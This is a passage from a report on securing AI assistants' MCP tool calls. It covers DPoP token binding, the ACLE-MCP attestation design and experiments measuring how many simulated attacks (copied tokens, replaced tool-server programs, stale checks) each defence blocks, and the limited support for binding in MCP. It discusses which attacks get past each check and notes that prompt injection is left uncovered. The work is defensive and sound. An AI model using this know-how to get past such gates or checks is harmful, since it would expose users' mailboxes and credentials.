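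Binding gives little protection against an attacker who controls the running tool server. The server must be able to sign requests to do its job, so the attacker can make it sign malicious ones too. The mail service then receives the right token with a valid proof from the usual machine. The intruder at Composio was in a similar position when he ran code where the company attached customers' credentials. A hardware key helps after the company removes the attacker, because he can't take the key with him. But the company must also revoke any tokens he obtained with a key of his own.

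The result is similar for prompt injection, since the employee's own application signs the request. DPoP does not protect the company's ticket key either, which is a plain API key with no fingerprint to compare.

### ACLE-MCP: checking the program that receives a call

Token binding lets a tool server check who is calling. The caller may also need to check that the tool server is still running the program the caller trusts. Even if the employee's assistant has permission to update a ticket, the operator might have restored an old version of the tool server with a known security hole, or a proxy might be forwarding requests to an undeclared program.

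*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra check for risky calls.

1. The AI application describes the call it wants to make, including the tool, the ticket, the permitted arguments and any other services the tool may contact.
2. A verifier examines evidence about the program that will handle the call and signs a short-lived result.
3. A lease issuer combines this result with the OAuth authorization and the caller's key. It issues a lease, a short-lived permission for that call and that program.
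4. A gate in front of the tool checks the token, the lease, the proof of the caller's key and the age of the verifier's result. It lets the call through only if all of them match.

Low-risk reads can skip the lease if both the application and the tool server's operator allow it. The gate blocks a risky call if any check fails.

Ding and colleagues compared five arrangements on four ordinary tasks and six types of attack, each repeated ten times. The last column shows the time within which 95% of ordinary requests finished.

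| Arrangement | What it checks | Attacks blocked | Time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth only | The access token | 0% | 12.20 |
| Check on connection | The program, once at the start | 0% | 17.30 |
| Stateful rules | Tool, arguments, order of calls and declared onward services | 83.3% | 11.06 |
| Limited permission | A short-lived permission, without a check of the program | 66.7% | 11.57 |
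| ACLE-MCP | All the checks in the design | 100% | 15.34 |

All five completed every ordinary task, but the six attacks mostly tested misuse of a permission, such as calling the wrong tool or performing steps out of order. They provide little evidence of whether someone has replaced the program.

In a second experiment, more relevant to that question, the team removed one component at a time and ran 190 attacks against each version. The complete design blocked all of them. Without proof of the caller's key, 20 succeeded, all involving a token or lease that another client had copied. Without the program check, 30 succeeded, involving compromised, replaced or mismatched programs. The two checks therefore catch different attacks, although the numbers depend on how many scenarios of each type the team wrote.

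The age of the verifier's result also matters, because an attacker can replace the program after the check. When the gate accepted only results up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack of this kind. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and with a limit of five seconds it blocked none.

ACLE-MCP took 3.14 milliseconds longer than OAuth alone in the first experiment, an increase of 25.7%. That figure is uncertain because each value comes from only 40 requests, so a few slow ones could change it. Two setups with extra checks were faster than OAuth alone, which suggests that chance affected the results. The delay would be small next to a model's response time, but the tests used a simulated verifier that kept recent results in memory, and checks of real hardware could take longer.

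The main experiments also simulated the OAuth authorization and the proof of the caller's key. In separate tests, the team connected the gate to a real login server and an MCP server, and verified evidence from a software imitation of a security chip. The team did not test DPoP-bound tokens or a complete chain of trust from real hardware. The design does not cover prompt injection, and it assumes that the verifier, lease issuer and gate are honest and that no request can bypass the gate.

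Even a working gate would only partly protect against an attacker inside the mail tool server. The verifier could detect a replaced program, but perhaps not an attacker who exploits a bug in the approved one without changing anything the verifier measures. The attacker also doesn't need to wait for a call from the employee's assistant, because the tool server already holds her mailbox token. To stop the attacker from using the token directly, the mail service would need its own gate, or the operator would have to control the tool server's outgoing connections.

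### Support in MCP, frameworks and other services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't currently require key-bound tokens. Its July 2026 authorization rules have clients send access tokens under the label "Bearer", which doesn't fit DPoP access tokens because they use their own label. Certificate-bound tokens would fit the rule, and so would bound refresh tokens, since they never go to the tool server. But the rules list neither DPoP nor RFC 8705, which defines certificate-bound tokens, among the standards they build on.

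The protocol's two official authorization extensions serve purposes other than token binding. According to the Model Context Protocol, one lets programs log in without a user, and the other lets an employer control access through its identity provider. Neither is active by default. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026), a plan for testing whether different companies' MCP products work together, lists OAuth 2.1, client metadata documents and the employer extension, but no token-binding method.

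A proposed change to MCP's Python SDK would offer DPoP as an option for clients and servers. DPoP sends its proof in an HTTP header, so it doesn't work without HTTP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), an individual draft from an eBay engineer, would package the token and the proof together so that binding also works without HTTP.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't bind tokens to their holders by default either. Dantuluri and Sundi gave MCP partial credit for sender-constrained credentials only because its tokens specify an audience.

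Support is better among login providers and in finance. Semicolony's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, a short glossary entry, reports that Auth0 and Okta offer DPoP alongside bearer tokens, and that bearer tokens alone are insufficient under FAPI 2.0, a security profile for financial services. As with shared signals, the employee's company can arrange binding for its own tool servers but depends on the mail provider to do so for the mailbox.
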